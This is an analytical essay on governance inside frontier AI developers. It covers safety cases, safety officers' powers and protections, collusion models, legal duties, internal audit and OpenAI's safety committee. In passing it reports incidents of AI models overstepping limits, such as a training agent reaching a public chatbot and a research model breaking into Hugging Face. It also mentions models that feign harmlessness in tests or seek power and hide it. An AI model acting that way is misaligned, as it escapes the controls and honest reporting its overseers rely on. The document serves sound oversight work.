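Some people who think about AI safety argue that no set of rules will be enough unless researchers and executives want to be careful. They are thinking of a common plan for developing powerful AI, in which a company uses each generation of models, under close control, to help make the next one safe. The plan only works if someone checks at every step whether the next model is safe to run, and if the company is prepared to stop for as long as that takes. Everyone with influence over the work, including engineers, would have to treat being ready to stop as one of their main jobs.

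They give several reasons why this is hard. Staff who don't believe in the danger will look for ways around slow procedures, and engineers have met enough pointless procedures to be suspicious of new ones. The signs that it is time to stop may be subtle, and are easy to miss when inconvenient. A halt leaves people idle and worried about their jobs, so pressure to resume builds quickly. A researcher who thinks the halt is silly can take the same work to a less careful company. On this view, an AI developer needs to make its safety culture one of its top three priorities, because other things will always come first if it is only seventh.

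In the earlier formula, this is an argument for raising v, since nobody can audit everything an engineer might notice and ignore. The hospital evidence supports a weaker version of the argument. In the transformed English unit, a few senior people wanted the change, and junior doctors followed because those people insisted. Conviction among influential senior researchers may therefore be enough, at least for steps that others can watch. It is less likely to be enough for unobserved work, such as spotting something odd in a log at night.

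Conviction can also fade. According to a second-hand account, staff at one laboratory that handled dangerous viruses worked in sealed suits and had to take about a month of safety training and pass an exam. They knew what they were handling, but some still put off changing a filter or a battery when the suit indicated it was due, and worked through the night without proper sleep. The account covers only one laboratory, but it resembles NASA's experience with foam on the shuttles.

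There are three good objections to putting culture first. The organisations with the best safety records, such as nuclear plants, mostly answer to strict regulators, so their culture may be a product of outside pressure. Some companies also use job design to make people want to find faults. Chip designers and makers of self-driving cars often have a separate testing team, sometimes bigger than the design team, whose job is to find as many important faults as possible. Its members can do that well without fearing the technology. Culture also changes slowly. A hospital group in Iowa reported a large fall in serious safety incidents, but it took about eight years, and an AI developer may have far less time.

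### Nothing agreed to count

An AI executive who wanted to copy O'Neill would first have to decide what to count. Nobody has an equivalent of infections per 1,000 catheter-days for the risk that a model causes a catastrophe. The number of catastrophes so far doesn't measure that risk, for the same reason that a clean record is weak evidence about a safety officer.

A company could record some indirect measures of safety, such as how often a model in use does something its testers had said it wouldn't do, or how long staff take to pause a run after a serious alert. The second measure would have revealed the delay in OpenAI's September incident. Improving these numbers is worthwhile, but a company could improve all of them and still be wrong about the danger that matters most, and experts don't agree on which numbers track it best.

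The executive also has to be careful in judging whether a rise in reports is good or bad. If reports of strange model behaviour double in a quarter, the models may be getting worse, or staff may have started to trust that reporting is safe. An executive who treats every rise as a failure will soon see fewer reports. As with the English blood samples, a team may have the fewest recorded problems because it tests the least.

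### A safety case for every training run

Suppose a chief executive who used to work in finance requires a safety case before any training run costing more than $1 million. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that something is safe enough for a stated purpose. The executive can't judge such an argument, but can make the rule, pay for the time needed to follow it, and decide how to react when it delays a run.

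The executive asks the safety officer to draft the rule. Instead of sending out a template, the officer persuades a senior engineer whom the others respect to write the first case, for a run the engineer wants to start. The four-page case explains what the new model might be able to do that the last one couldn't, what the team would see if something went wrong, and what result would make them stop. The company sets aside computing time for the checks so that they don't compete with the run.

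Three weeks later, another engineer is watching a run at two in the morning. The run's safety case requires her to stop it if the model tries to access the internet more than once in 10,000 tasks. She counts four attempts and stops the run, which leaves $300,000 worth of computing time unused. The head of research is annoyed and thinks the attempts were harmless. The executive can't tell who is right, but can read the safety case, see that she followed it, and thank her in front of the team before anyone discusses whether the limit was too strict. If the executive first asks who approved the loss of $300,000, the next engineer will probably let the run continue until morning. The engineer who stopped the run will judge the rule by how the executive responds, though what formal authority she should have is a separate question.

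Within a year the rule could be empty in several ways, and a lay executive could detect most of them:

| How the rule turns hollow | What the executive could look for |
|---|---|
| Teams split large runs to avoid it | Many runs costing $950,000 and hardly any costing $1,050,000 |
| Staff write the case after the decision | Cases dated after the team had booked its chips or started work |
| Staff reuse an old case | An engineer on the run who can't explain what is different this time |
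| The stopping point is too vague to reach | No number in it, and no run that has ever come close |
| Reviewers approve everything | Dozens of approvals with no changes |

Comparing the wording of different safety cases is no longer a reasonable check for copying, because a language model can write an original-sounding one in a minute. An engineer's spoken explanation of the case to a colleague from another team is harder to fake.

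Forty approvals in a row without a single change suggest either that the cases are very good or that reviewers aren't reading them closely, and the executive can't tell which from the approvals alone. If one case in ten had a serious flaw and reviewers always caught it, the chance of such a run would be about 1.5%, or 13% if one case in 20 did.

The safety officer could estimate how many faults reviewers miss by asking a trusted engineer to plant one serious mistake in each of ten draft cases. Any of these drafts that passed review would be withdrawn before a run depended on it. Suppose reviewers catch three of the ten planted mistakes and find six real faults over the same period. If real faults are about as hard to spot as planted ones, there were about 20 real faults and reviewers missed about 14. The executive can understand that result without technical training. But if the engineer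 makes the planted mistakes too obvious, the reviewers will look better than they are.

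## What powers and protections should a safety officer have?

A safety officer who wants to stop a training run or a launch needs a written mandate to cite, just as the engineer who stopped a run at two in the morning could cite a number in the safety case. The mandate states what the officer must do and what they may decide, see and spend. Criticism of OpenAI's rules has focused on the lack of a veto clause, but an officer can hold a veto and still have almost no influence.

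### Formal and real authority

Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. A minister who signs forty papers in an evening has formal authority over all of them, but the civil servants who wrote them have real authority over most.

In the economists' model, a boss and a subordinate look for a project. Some projects would be disastrous, so neither will pick one blindly. The boss learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e. A boss who knows picks her own favourite, which is worth B to her. A boss who doesn't know accepts an informed subordinate's proposal, which is worth α × B to her on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when their interests are closer. Before subtracting the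 effort of finding out, she can expect

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B.

If E is 10% and e is 90%, the boss chooses the project in 10% of cases and the subordinate in 81%, although the boss has the right to decide in every case. In the remaining 9%, neither knows enough to act.

A safety officer who has a veto but reads only the launch team's summary is in this boss's position. The officer could veto everything they didn't understand, but executives would soon look for a new officer. The next table uses invented figures to show the share of dangerous releases that an officer stops. This share is the chance of finding the danger multiplied by the chance that the finding stops the release.

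| Officer's position | Finds the danger | Finding stops the release | Dangerous releases stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto, but sees only the team's summary | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Advice only, with own staff and tests | 70% | 50% | 35% |
| Veto, with own staff and tests | 70% | 100% | 70% |
| The same, but fear of dismissal stops the officer using the veto half the time | 70% | 50% | 35% |

On these figures, a well-informed adviser stops more than three times as many dangerous releases as a badly informed officer with a veto. Giving the well-informed adviser a veto would stop even more, but fear of dismissal cancels that entire gain.

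Aghion and Tirole also found that a subordinate searches less as E, the boss's chance of being informed, rises, because the subordinate benefits fully from the search only when the boss doesn't step in. If each additional bit of searching is steadily harder, raising E from 10% to 70% cuts the subordinate's search by two-thirds. Researchers who expect the safety officer to redesign their launch plan likewise have less reason to write a careful one. The officer can limit this effect by marking the fault in a bad plan and sending it back for the team to fix.

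In the economists' account, real authority shifts to subordinates when a superior is overloaded or a decision is urgent. An executive can therefore weaken a safety officer without changing the officer's mandate, for example by scheduling eight reviews in the same month.

### The power to stop

A safety officer with the power to stop releases could block a launch that executives want to go ahead with despite a warning, but that power would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. According to a Japanese news summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release. The power therefore has to cover training, testing and staff use as well. Staff use is a large step because OpenAI's models can then reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages.

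Stopping a training run also requires a working switch. In the September incident, when an agent in training reached a public chatbot, a person began looking at the alert three minutes after the monitoring system raised it, but the run continued for hours. Control Room, the system OpenAI introduced afterwards, gives every research job its own identifier. The software that runs the model needs authorization from Control Room before it can produce any output, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Once someone halts the job, Control Room denies authorization and output ends within 35 seconds. Researchers don't have to build a stop function into their own programs. If Control Room breaks down, frontier research models stop too. A mandate at a company with such a switch should name both who may halt a job and who may restart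 it.

An officer who can halt a run will sometimes do so by mistake. Suppose an idle run costs $1 million a day and the officer orders ten half-day halts in a year, nine of them mistaken. The halts cost $5 million in total, so the tenth has to prevent more than $5 million of harm to justify them. A catastrophe would do much more harm than that. Delaying a launch by a month costs far more than these short halts, so a company could reasonably let the officer halt a run for a few days without approval and require a board committee's agreement for anything longer.

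Executives can get around a safety officer's power over releases by changing what counts as a release. For example, they can call a launch a "preview" or give the model to 500 "trusted partners" first. It is safer to define the power by who can use the model and what the model can access.

### Access, staff and computing power

The officer needs the right to see test results as they arrive, run tests on unreleased models, and question staff without their managers present. These rights address the concealment problem in the theory of friendly boards, where an executive gains by withholding information if the officer has no other source.

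A safety officer's right to see records is useless if the company never made them. Constantin reported that OpenAI's monitoring was not running on the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated the model. An officer with full access to the monitoring system would have found no records of that model. The officer's mandate should therefore include deciding which runs the company monitors, since the people who start a run are the most likely to think it harmless.

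Wider access increases security risk, because each extra person who can use an unreleased model is someone a thief might bribe or trick. OpenAI protects its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, with measures such as approval by several people. A safety officer seldom needs a copy of the weights, and permission to run tests on the company's own machines is usually enough. The easiest way to weaken an access clause is to grant access "on request", which helps only an officer who already knows what to ask for.

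A safety officer's guarantee of computing power should specify an amount and a schedule. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI's leadership is responsible for providing resources, but OpenAI set no amount. It had promised the Superalignment team a specific share of its computing power, but reportedly without a yearly schedule. A better clause would give the officer, say, 2% of the company's computing power each quarter, with unused hours returned to research every week so that few chips sit idle. Even then, a company could deliver the hours on chips too old to run its newest model, or run product jobs ahead of safety jobs, so the clause has to specify priority as well as quantity.

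A safety officer also needs control over staff pay, because an officer who has a budget for ten staff but can't set their salaries will lose the best of them to research teams that can offer more.

### Reaching the board, and keeping the job

If the officer's warnings reach the board through the chief executive, the chief executive can soften them. The usual remedy is for the officer to meet privately with a board committee every quarter and to have the right to call a meeting at any time. These meetings take some of the directors' time and probably make the chief executive trust the officer less. They achieve little if the officer gets five minutes at the end of a long agenda, or if executives edit the slides. Paul Moore lost his job at HBOS even though he had access to its board, so access alone does not protect an officer from dismissal.

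Protection against dismissal directly changes the officer's decisions. In the earlier threshold model, a one-in-five chance of dismissal doubled the officer's threshold from 10% to 20%. A contract that cut that chance to one in 50 would lower the threshold to 11%. A fixed four-year term, with dismissal only by the board and only for stated reasons, might reduce the chance by about that much.

A guaranteed term also keeps a bad officer in place. In the earlier screening example, a lay chief executive choosing alone had a 14% chance of picking someone competent, so a guaranteed four-year term would usually protect the wrong person. Protection makes much more sense after an expert panel has helped choose the officer, and perhaps after a trial year. At the end of that year, the panel and the board would decide, without the chief executive, whether to confirm the officer.

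A company can usually get rid of an awkward post without dismissing anyone. James Crosby removed Moore through a reorganisation. OpenAI's Head of Preparedness moved to a narrower role about six months after starting. Nothing public suggests that the move was a penalty, but a mandate that protected the post would have required the board to approve the change. The protection should cover the officer's duties, staff and budget as well as the job.

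The officer should receive a flat salary with no launch bonus, which both the theory and the bank evidence favour. The board should set the salary, because executives could otherwise punish an objection at the next pay review. Any shares should come with a long ban on selling. The contract should also let the officer keep vested shares after leaving, whatever he or she then says about the company's safety. Anthropic went some way towards this in its October 2024 policy, promising that any agreement not to disparage the company would leave staff free to raise safety concerns and to disclose that the agreement existed.

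### Written reasons

The officer should give written reasons for each recommendation, an executive who rejects it should give written reasons for doing so, and the board committee should receive both documents. Without these records, an executive could override a warning and nobody could later show that it had existed. In the threshold model, a record also gives an officer who expects to be overruled a much stronger reason to object.

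In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promises to record the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning. Its May 2026 regulatory document adds a written justification for accepting a model's remaining risks, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Including those conditions is useful because a later reader can check them. But neither document specifically obliges an executive to answer the group's objections. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, OpenAI argued that developers should require structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star".

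Written reasons create legal risk, since a plaintiff's lawyer can quote them in court. The company will probably respond by having its lawyers write them in words that would fit any model. A reader can check for this by seeing whether the reasons include a result that would have changed the decision if it had come out differently.

### What the companies' texts provide

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI, August to November 2026 | Anthropic, October 2024 | Anthropic, by May 2026 |
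|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to proceed | Leadership decides and may reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice | A safety review before each new stage; the group may review the result | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer together | Version 3 rewrote the process; the change log does not mention the officer |
| Body above management | Board committee reviews; board may reverse | The same committee oversees | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust informed | Trust can request outside review of risk reports and must approve the reviewers |
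| Stopping work in progress | Halt at the Critical level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Staff pause after a top alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is false | Required if safeguards fell short of the model's abilities | Company states that it remains free to pause |
| Reports of breaches | Any employee may raise concerns | Any employee may propose an incident for publication | Staff could report anonymously to the officer | More reporting channels, and informal questions |

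In August, OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework and described its new monitoring and security in detail, but it did not change the decision rules or settle the question of overrides. At the end of September, it was still working on a framework for its training practices. The November paper, *Managing frontier AI risk*, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group.

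That "may" could be a step back from the 2025 text, which makes the group responsible for assessing every covered deployment. But the November paper also covers decisions within research, which come up far more often, and a committee could hardly meet for each one. Until OpenAI publishes new decision rules, it is safest to assume the 2025 ones still apply and leadership can still overrule the group.

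The group now makes the final decision when staff disagree over whether OpenAI should publicly disclose an incident in which a model misbehaved, according to 日本時事新聞. This power is small, but it matters because executives have an obvious interest in keeping such incidents quiet.

Another clause in the 2025 text is weaker than it looks. It requires OpenAI to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough. But OpenAI writes that specification and its leadership approves it, so the people who want to resume development also decide when it can resume.

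Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer had a wider mandate than anyone at OpenAI. Under the October 2024 policy, the officer shared the decision on each model, reviewed major contracts for consistency with the policy, monitored whether work under the policy had enough resources, and had to tell the board promptly about breaches that posed a material risk. Staff could report breaches to the officer anonymously, and reports about the officer's own conduct went to directors instead. The weak point was the choice of Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who had great influence over colleagues but also a very large personal stake in the company's success.

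By 2026 the emphasis had moved from the officer to the Trust. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the Trust also receives regular briefings. Such outside review keeps people who don't work for the chief executive better informed. But it usually takes longer than a launch decision allows, so it can't replace someone inside the company who has the power to block a launch in time.

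### Should executives be able to override the safety group?

The Future of Life Institute makes a good case for ending the OpenAI leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. Leadership already controls the group's membership and what happens to its advice. Executives are also responsible for revenue, and in the earlier model a company loyal to its shareholders accepts ten times as much risk as the public would. No public record shows whether OpenAI's leadership has ever used the override, so outsiders can't judge whether it has used it well.

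Defenders of the override can point out that somebody has to weigh the downsides of waiting, and a safety group has little reason to. In the threshold model, an officer who is blamed only for disasters objects to nearly everything. Delay can itself be dangerous, for example when a new version of a model fixes a security flaw that attackers are already using. Leaving the decision to a single accountable chief executive also makes it clear whom to blame, as it was when Michael Griffin overrode NASA's chief engineer and head of safety in 2006.

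But accountability requires someone who learns of the decision and can act on it. Griffin, as the head of a government agency, explained his decision in public. A chief executive who overrules a committee in private is accountable only to a board, and OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023 but could not prevent his return.

Making the group's refusal final could also backfire if leadership still appointed the members each year, because it would have a stronger reason to choose people who never refuse. Anyone who holds a veto therefore has to be someone the executives did not appoint and cannot remove.

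When the chief executive and the safety officer must both approve a model, as at Anthropic in 2024, fewer dangerous models get through but more safe ones are delayed. Suppose each would wrongly clear a dangerous model 30% of the time and wrongly block a safe one 10% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both would clear a dangerous model only 9% of the time, but at least one would block a safe model 19% of the time. The company would delay nearly twice as many safe models and let through less than a third as many dangerous ones. The extra delays are worth it when the potential harm is severe, although two people who read the same summary won't make unrelated mistakes.

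OpenAI already has a body that could decide a dispute, the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. When the company restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured a commitment that the committee could halt a release even if the company's own thresholds allowed it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, describes safety decisions as the narrow domain in which the nonprofit kept full control, and argues that the nonprofit must answer for the Hugging Face incident. However, the committee can use its power to halt a release only if it is informed in time.

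It would probably be best to let leadership stop a model that the group would allow, but to have the committee decide before release whenever leadership wants to release a model that the group would stop. The committee would receive written reasons from both sides and have perhaps five days to decide, with an exception for urgent security fixes. It should also appoint the group's members. This arrangement would add no burden when leadership and the group agree, as they seem to have done over GPT-6.1 Astra. According to thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Altman put that decision in the "normal course" category.

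### The data protection officer

Since 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required many organisations to appoint a data protection officer, who advises on the law and monitors compliance. Under Article 38, the employer must involve the officer "properly and in a timely manner" in all data protection issues, and provide resources and access to personal data. The employer may not instruct the officer on how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management and may hold other duties only if they create no conflict of interest.

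A data protection officer has no veto. Guidance from Europe's privacy regulators recommends that an organisation record its reasons when it rejects the officer's advice, and that the officer be able to present a dissenting opinion to top management. A safety officer modelled on this role would be a well-protected adviser (second row of the first table above).

Courts have had to decide whether a company can use a reorganisation to remove an internal officer. In 2018 the German company Leistritz dismissed its data protection officer in a reorganisation that moved the work to an outside firm. German law is stricter than the GDPR and allows dismissal only for just cause, and the German courts held that the reorganisation did not qualify. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice accepted the German rule, provided that the rule did not keep an unqualified officer in post. Moore would have had a much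 stronger position at HBOS under such a law.

A developer can also undermine a safety officer's independence by giving the officer a conflicting job. In 2020 Belgium's regulator fined a company €50,000 because its data protection officer also ran the compliance, risk and audit departments, and so had to supervise decisions he had made himself. Saachi Jain's department at OpenAI raises a similar difficulty because it both builds safeguards and helps judge whether they are adequate.

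Legal protection has not guaranteed that employers listen to data protection officers. A joint review by European regulators, published in January 2024, found that some officers lacked resources, held conflicting roles or did not report to top management, more than five years after the law forbade all three. A safety officer deciding whether a model can attack "many" hardened systems lacks the detailed statute and the regulator that data protection officers can consult.

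### Making senior managers personally liable

After its banks failed, Britain made their senior managers individually accountable. The parliamentary commission that reported on HBOS in 2013 found that senior bankers escaped blame because responsibility was always collective. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which took effect in March 2016. A regulator must approve a bank's top managers, including the chief executive and the chief risk officer, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can fine or ban the manager, but they must show that the manager failed to take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably have taken.

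An earlier version would have required managers to prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but the government dropped that requirement before the regime began. A separate criminal offence covers reckless decisions that cause a bank to fail, with a maximum sentence of seven years.

Two cases show how the rules could apply to an AI developer. In 2023 regulators fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 over a computer migration that locked many customers out of their accounts. He had relied on a supplier's assurances of readiness without checking them well enough. A chief executive who accepts a two-page safety summary on launch day makes much the same mistake. In 2018 regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify the writer of an anonymous letter of complaint. Penalties like this make retaliation personally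 risky for chief executives, who are the people most able to order it.

Liability would lower executives' thresholds, just as deferred pay lowers the officer's. But managers may spend their time building a record of reasonable steps, and good candidates may refuse the job. The worst version would make the safety officer liable but not the chief executive, because the officer would be blamed for decisions that someone else has the power to make. Whoever makes the final decision should be liable as bankers are, and an officer who only advises needs the protection that data protection officers have.

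OpenAI's current regulatory document names no individual executive who would answer for a failure. Its section on responsibility for managing risk names two companies, OpenAI OpCo LLC for California's law and OpenAI Ireland Limited for the EU's code, and gives the Irish company's directors oversight for EU purposes.

### What AI law requires inside a company

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has the most detailed rules on internal roles. It is voluntary, but a developer that signs can use it to show that it meets the AI Act. Its eighth safety commitment divides responsibility for severe risks into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance (independent checking). Ownership belongs with executives such as the head of research. Monitoring belongs with at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also be responsible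 for research or product development.

A developer that follows this division is presumed to have met the measure, but a developer may instead try to meet it another way. Mia Glaese's post as OpenAI's vice president of research and safety would not fit the monitoring role as the code describes it. That doesn't put OpenAI in breach, because it could assign the role to someone else, such as its chief compliance officer.

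The code also requires signatories to give these people appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. It sets no minimum, so each company decides what is appropriate, and regulators can dispute that decision afterwards. The code treats an absence of retaliation as one sign of a healthy company culture, and calls for companies to tell workers about their whistleblower policy every year.

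California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. The framework must describe "internal governance practices" that ensure the company carries out its procedures, but the Act does not require a safety officer, a veto or a reporting line. It can protect an officer's powers indirectly. If a developer writes those powers into its framework, ignoring them becomes a violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million, which is small compared with the cost of a delayed launch. A company can avoid this liability by keeping the powers in a different document. OpenAI's legal framework only refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for further detail on deployment decisions, and it is unclear whether that reference makes the decision rules binding.

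The whistleblower rules in SB 53 protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which would include any safety officer. A developer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, their own manager or a colleague with power to investigate. An employee who sues must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and pass reports to their directors every quarter. This gives junior staff a route to the board that the chief executive doesn't control.

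The rules protect staff who report to a short list of recipients, which excludes journalists and independent evaluators such as METR. Two of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 say they lost their jobs over contact with outside organisations of that kind. A pretraining engineer who notices a danger by chance may also fall outside these rules, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

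New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have made developers designate senior staff responsible for compliance. The governor signed it that December on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's law, and it now relies on a published framework that describes internal governance. The Act has no whistleblower section, so staff in New York rely on a general labour law that protects any employee, former employee or individual contractor who reports a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety to a supervisor or a public body. That law covers more people than California's AI rules, including the pretraining engineer, but it doesn't require an anonymous channel or reports to directors.

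## Who checks the safety officer?

A fixed term, a budget and the power to stop a launch make it hard for executives to pressure a safety officer. These protections would also shield an officer who stopped looking carefully or came to agree with the researchers about every risk. Someone has to check the officer's work, but the researchers or executives could win that person over too.

### Why a supervisor may side with the supervised

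Jean Tirole modelled this problem in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). In his model, a principal owns the organisation, an agent does the work, and a supervisor watches the agent and reports to the principal. At an AI developer, these could be the board, a research leader and the safety officer. The supervisor does not always find evidence about the agent, and can hide evidence but not invent it. An agent who would suffer from a report therefore has a reason to offer the supervisor something in return for claiming to have found nothing.

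The principal can't see this bargain but can make it unprofitable by paying the supervisor at least as much for reporting damaging evidence as the agent could offer for hiding it. The principal doesn't need to reward reports of evidence that helps the agent, because the agent already wants the supervisor to report it.

A research leader at an AI developer who wanted the safety officer not to report a fault could promise a future job, lend computing time or add the officer's name to a paper, but would rarely offer cash. Suppose a launch is worth $400,000 to the leader, and a favour that costs the leader $1 is worth 50 cents to the officer. The leader could then offer favours worth up to $200,000 to the officer, so the board would have to pay the officer at least that much for each serious fault reported.

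In *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (1993), Fred Kofman and Jacques Lawarrée consider adding an outside auditor who does not collude but is expensive. The principal doesn't need to hire the outsider every time, because occasional outside audits can keep the internal auditor honest if the penalty for a false clean report is large enough.

The example extends to this case. Let G be the leader's gain from the launch and k the share of a favour's value that reaches the officer. The outsider checks a clean report with probability a and finds a hidden fault with probability d. If that happens, the officer loses P and the leader loses Q. The officer does better to be honest if the reward for reporting a fault is at least

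k × (G − a × d × Q) − a × d × P.

The figures below are invented and set each penalty at $500,000.

| How often the outsider checks a clean report | Chance of finding a hidden fault | Who pays a penalty | Reward needed per fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | – | – | $200,000 |
| One time in four | 80% | Officer | $100,000 |
| One time in four | 80% | Officer and leader | $50,000 |
| One time in three | 80% | Officer and leader | None |
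| One time in three | 20% | Officer and leader | $150,000 |

If an outsider can find the fault, having them check one in three clean reports makes the reward unnecessary, but an outsider who usually misses the fault does little good.

On cost alone, the board might still prefer the reward to outside checks. If one release in ten has a serious fault, a $200,000 reward costs an average of $20,000 per release. Checking a third of the other nine would be cheaper only if each check cost less than about $67,000, and a thorough review of a frontier model probably costs much more. But the supervisor in Tirole's model could not invent evidence, whereas a safety officer rewarded for finding faults could call a doubtful test result a fault, and nobody could easily prove otherwise. Outside checks let the board pay the officer a flat salary, which the theories of pay discussed earlier support.

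Collusion doesn't need an explicit offer. An officer who owns shares already gains from a launch, and one who has been friendly with the same researchers for four years may give them the benefit of the doubt. American law requires audit firms to replace the partner who leads a listed company's audit every five years. An AI developer could likewise rotate the safety staff who review each research team, though the newcomers would need time to learn how the team works.

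### Internal audit

Most listed companies divide responsibility for risk into three lines. The first is the people whose work creates the risk, which at an AI developer means the research and product teams. The second, which includes the safety officer, advises and challenges the first. The third is internal audit, a team independent of management that tells the board whether the company's risk management works.

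*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) treats the board as a principal that knows less than its executives. Outside directors work part-time and depend on information from executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. A safety officer estimates the risk for the board, and the head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust that estimate.

Schuett gave four reasons why a developer's tests might mislead its board, and most of them suggest a task for an auditor. The company may never test for some abilities, so auditors could examine how it chooses its tests and compare them with other developers' tests. Results from the laboratory may not predict behaviour in use, so auditors could try to forecast later results from early ones. The people who build a model often test it during training, so auditors could sit in when they discuss the results.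 Finally, a capable model might pretend to be harmless during a test, which auditors could look for only if they had considerable technical skill.

He also suggested that internal audit could receive complaints from staff. An engineer whose research lead threatens to fire them could go to an auditor who doesn't work for that lead, and the auditor could take the matter to the board without sensitive information leaving the company.

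Schuett conceded three limits of internal audit. First, auditors annoy busy people and slow decisions. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and he thought auditors would plausibly have found flaws in the methods and delayed the release by further weeks or months. Second, senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are independent on paper, which is Tirole's problem one level up. Third, few people understand both AI and auditing, so developers would have to train auditors in AI and AI specialists in auditing. He cited studies from other industries that link internal audit with stronger controls and less fraud, but this may be because well-run companies are more likely to pay for good auditors.

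Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, worked out the practical choices. They distinguished three levels at which auditors could work:

| Level | What auditors would check | How soon findings go out of date | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests reflect what the model really does | Quickly | Whether a thief could copy the model |
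| System | Whether monitoring, access controls and emergency procedures work | More slowly | How dangerous the model is |
| Governance | Whether the right people decide, with the right information | Slowest | Whether the technical safeguards work |

Governance audits are the cheapest and least disruptive, so a company under pressure will be tempted to stop there. Gomez and colleagues warned against this, citing Equifax, a credit agency that had documented risks and incident-handling procedures but left known software flaws unpatched, which hackers exploited in 2017. OpenAI's incident of September 2026 is a similar case. A governance auditor would have found a written rule that staff should pause an activity within 30 minutes of a serious alert, but a system auditor who staged a false alarm might have found that a run could continue for hours.

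They favoured a head of audit on the company's staff who brings in outside specialists for particular jobs. The specialists add skill and credibility, while the most sensitive material stays with employees. An auditor recruited from the safety team should wait before auditing safeguards he or she helped design. A company can also start with outside auditors and build its own team later, as the British bank Monzo did between 2018 and 2024.

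Keeping audits in step with model releases is harder. High-risk areas usually get an audit once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cited an estimate that major AI models come out about every 110 days, so about three would come out between yearly audits. Unscheduled reviews take six to eight weeks, around half the time between releases, so even these are better for checking the company's procedures than a single launch decision. Continuous automated checks are faster, but someone has to audit the software that performs them.

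Internal audit standards give the board the final say over appointing and dismissing the head of audit, and auditors expect access to all of a company's records, systems and staff. For model weights, Gomez and colleagues suggested supervised sessions in a secure room. If the company refuses access, auditors should state that they can offer only limited assurance. Auditors cannot stop a launch. They report any faults they find to the board, and the directors decide what to do about them.

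Schuett saw no sign that any frontier developer had an internal audit team of this kind, though his information dates from 2024 at the latest. Internal audit is standard at listed companies, so with its flotation Anthropic probably has a team now or soon will. But auditors have traditionally focused on finance, and a team that checks revenue figures would not notice a badly designed test for biological weapons.

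### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Zico Kolter, a professor of computer science, chairs the committee and may attend the company's board meetings as an observer. The committee can require safeguards and halt a release. Its power to halt a release comes from commitments OpenAI made to two state attorneys general in October 2025, when it needed them not to oppose its restructuring. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

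That last commitment addresses the gap between a company's threshold for stopping a release and the public's stricter one. A legal duty can require directors to use the public's threshold, but it can't make them see the evidence the same way. The two boards also share a chair, Bret Taylor.

No public record shows whether the committee has used its power. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that it could ask for delays until the company met certain conditions, but he would not say whether it had ever halted a release. The members also have other jobs, so they depend on the company for information. An internal audit team that reported to the committee would give it its own source of information.

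In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and the committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and then founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He is also a non-voting observer on the company's board and advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk that rapidly advancing AI causes a catastrophic and irreversible loss of human control at about 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He stressed that these figures were his beliefs, not the output of a model. He gave two reasons. Companies may soon automate AI research, which could speed up progress so much that superintelligent systems follow within months. They also train AI agents to maximize reward, which could lead the agents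 to seek power and hide what they have done.

He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on course to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, but he joined because he believed OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it "rises to the occasion". He called his decision neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's practices, and wrote that outsiders should judge every developer by behaviour and results they can verify.

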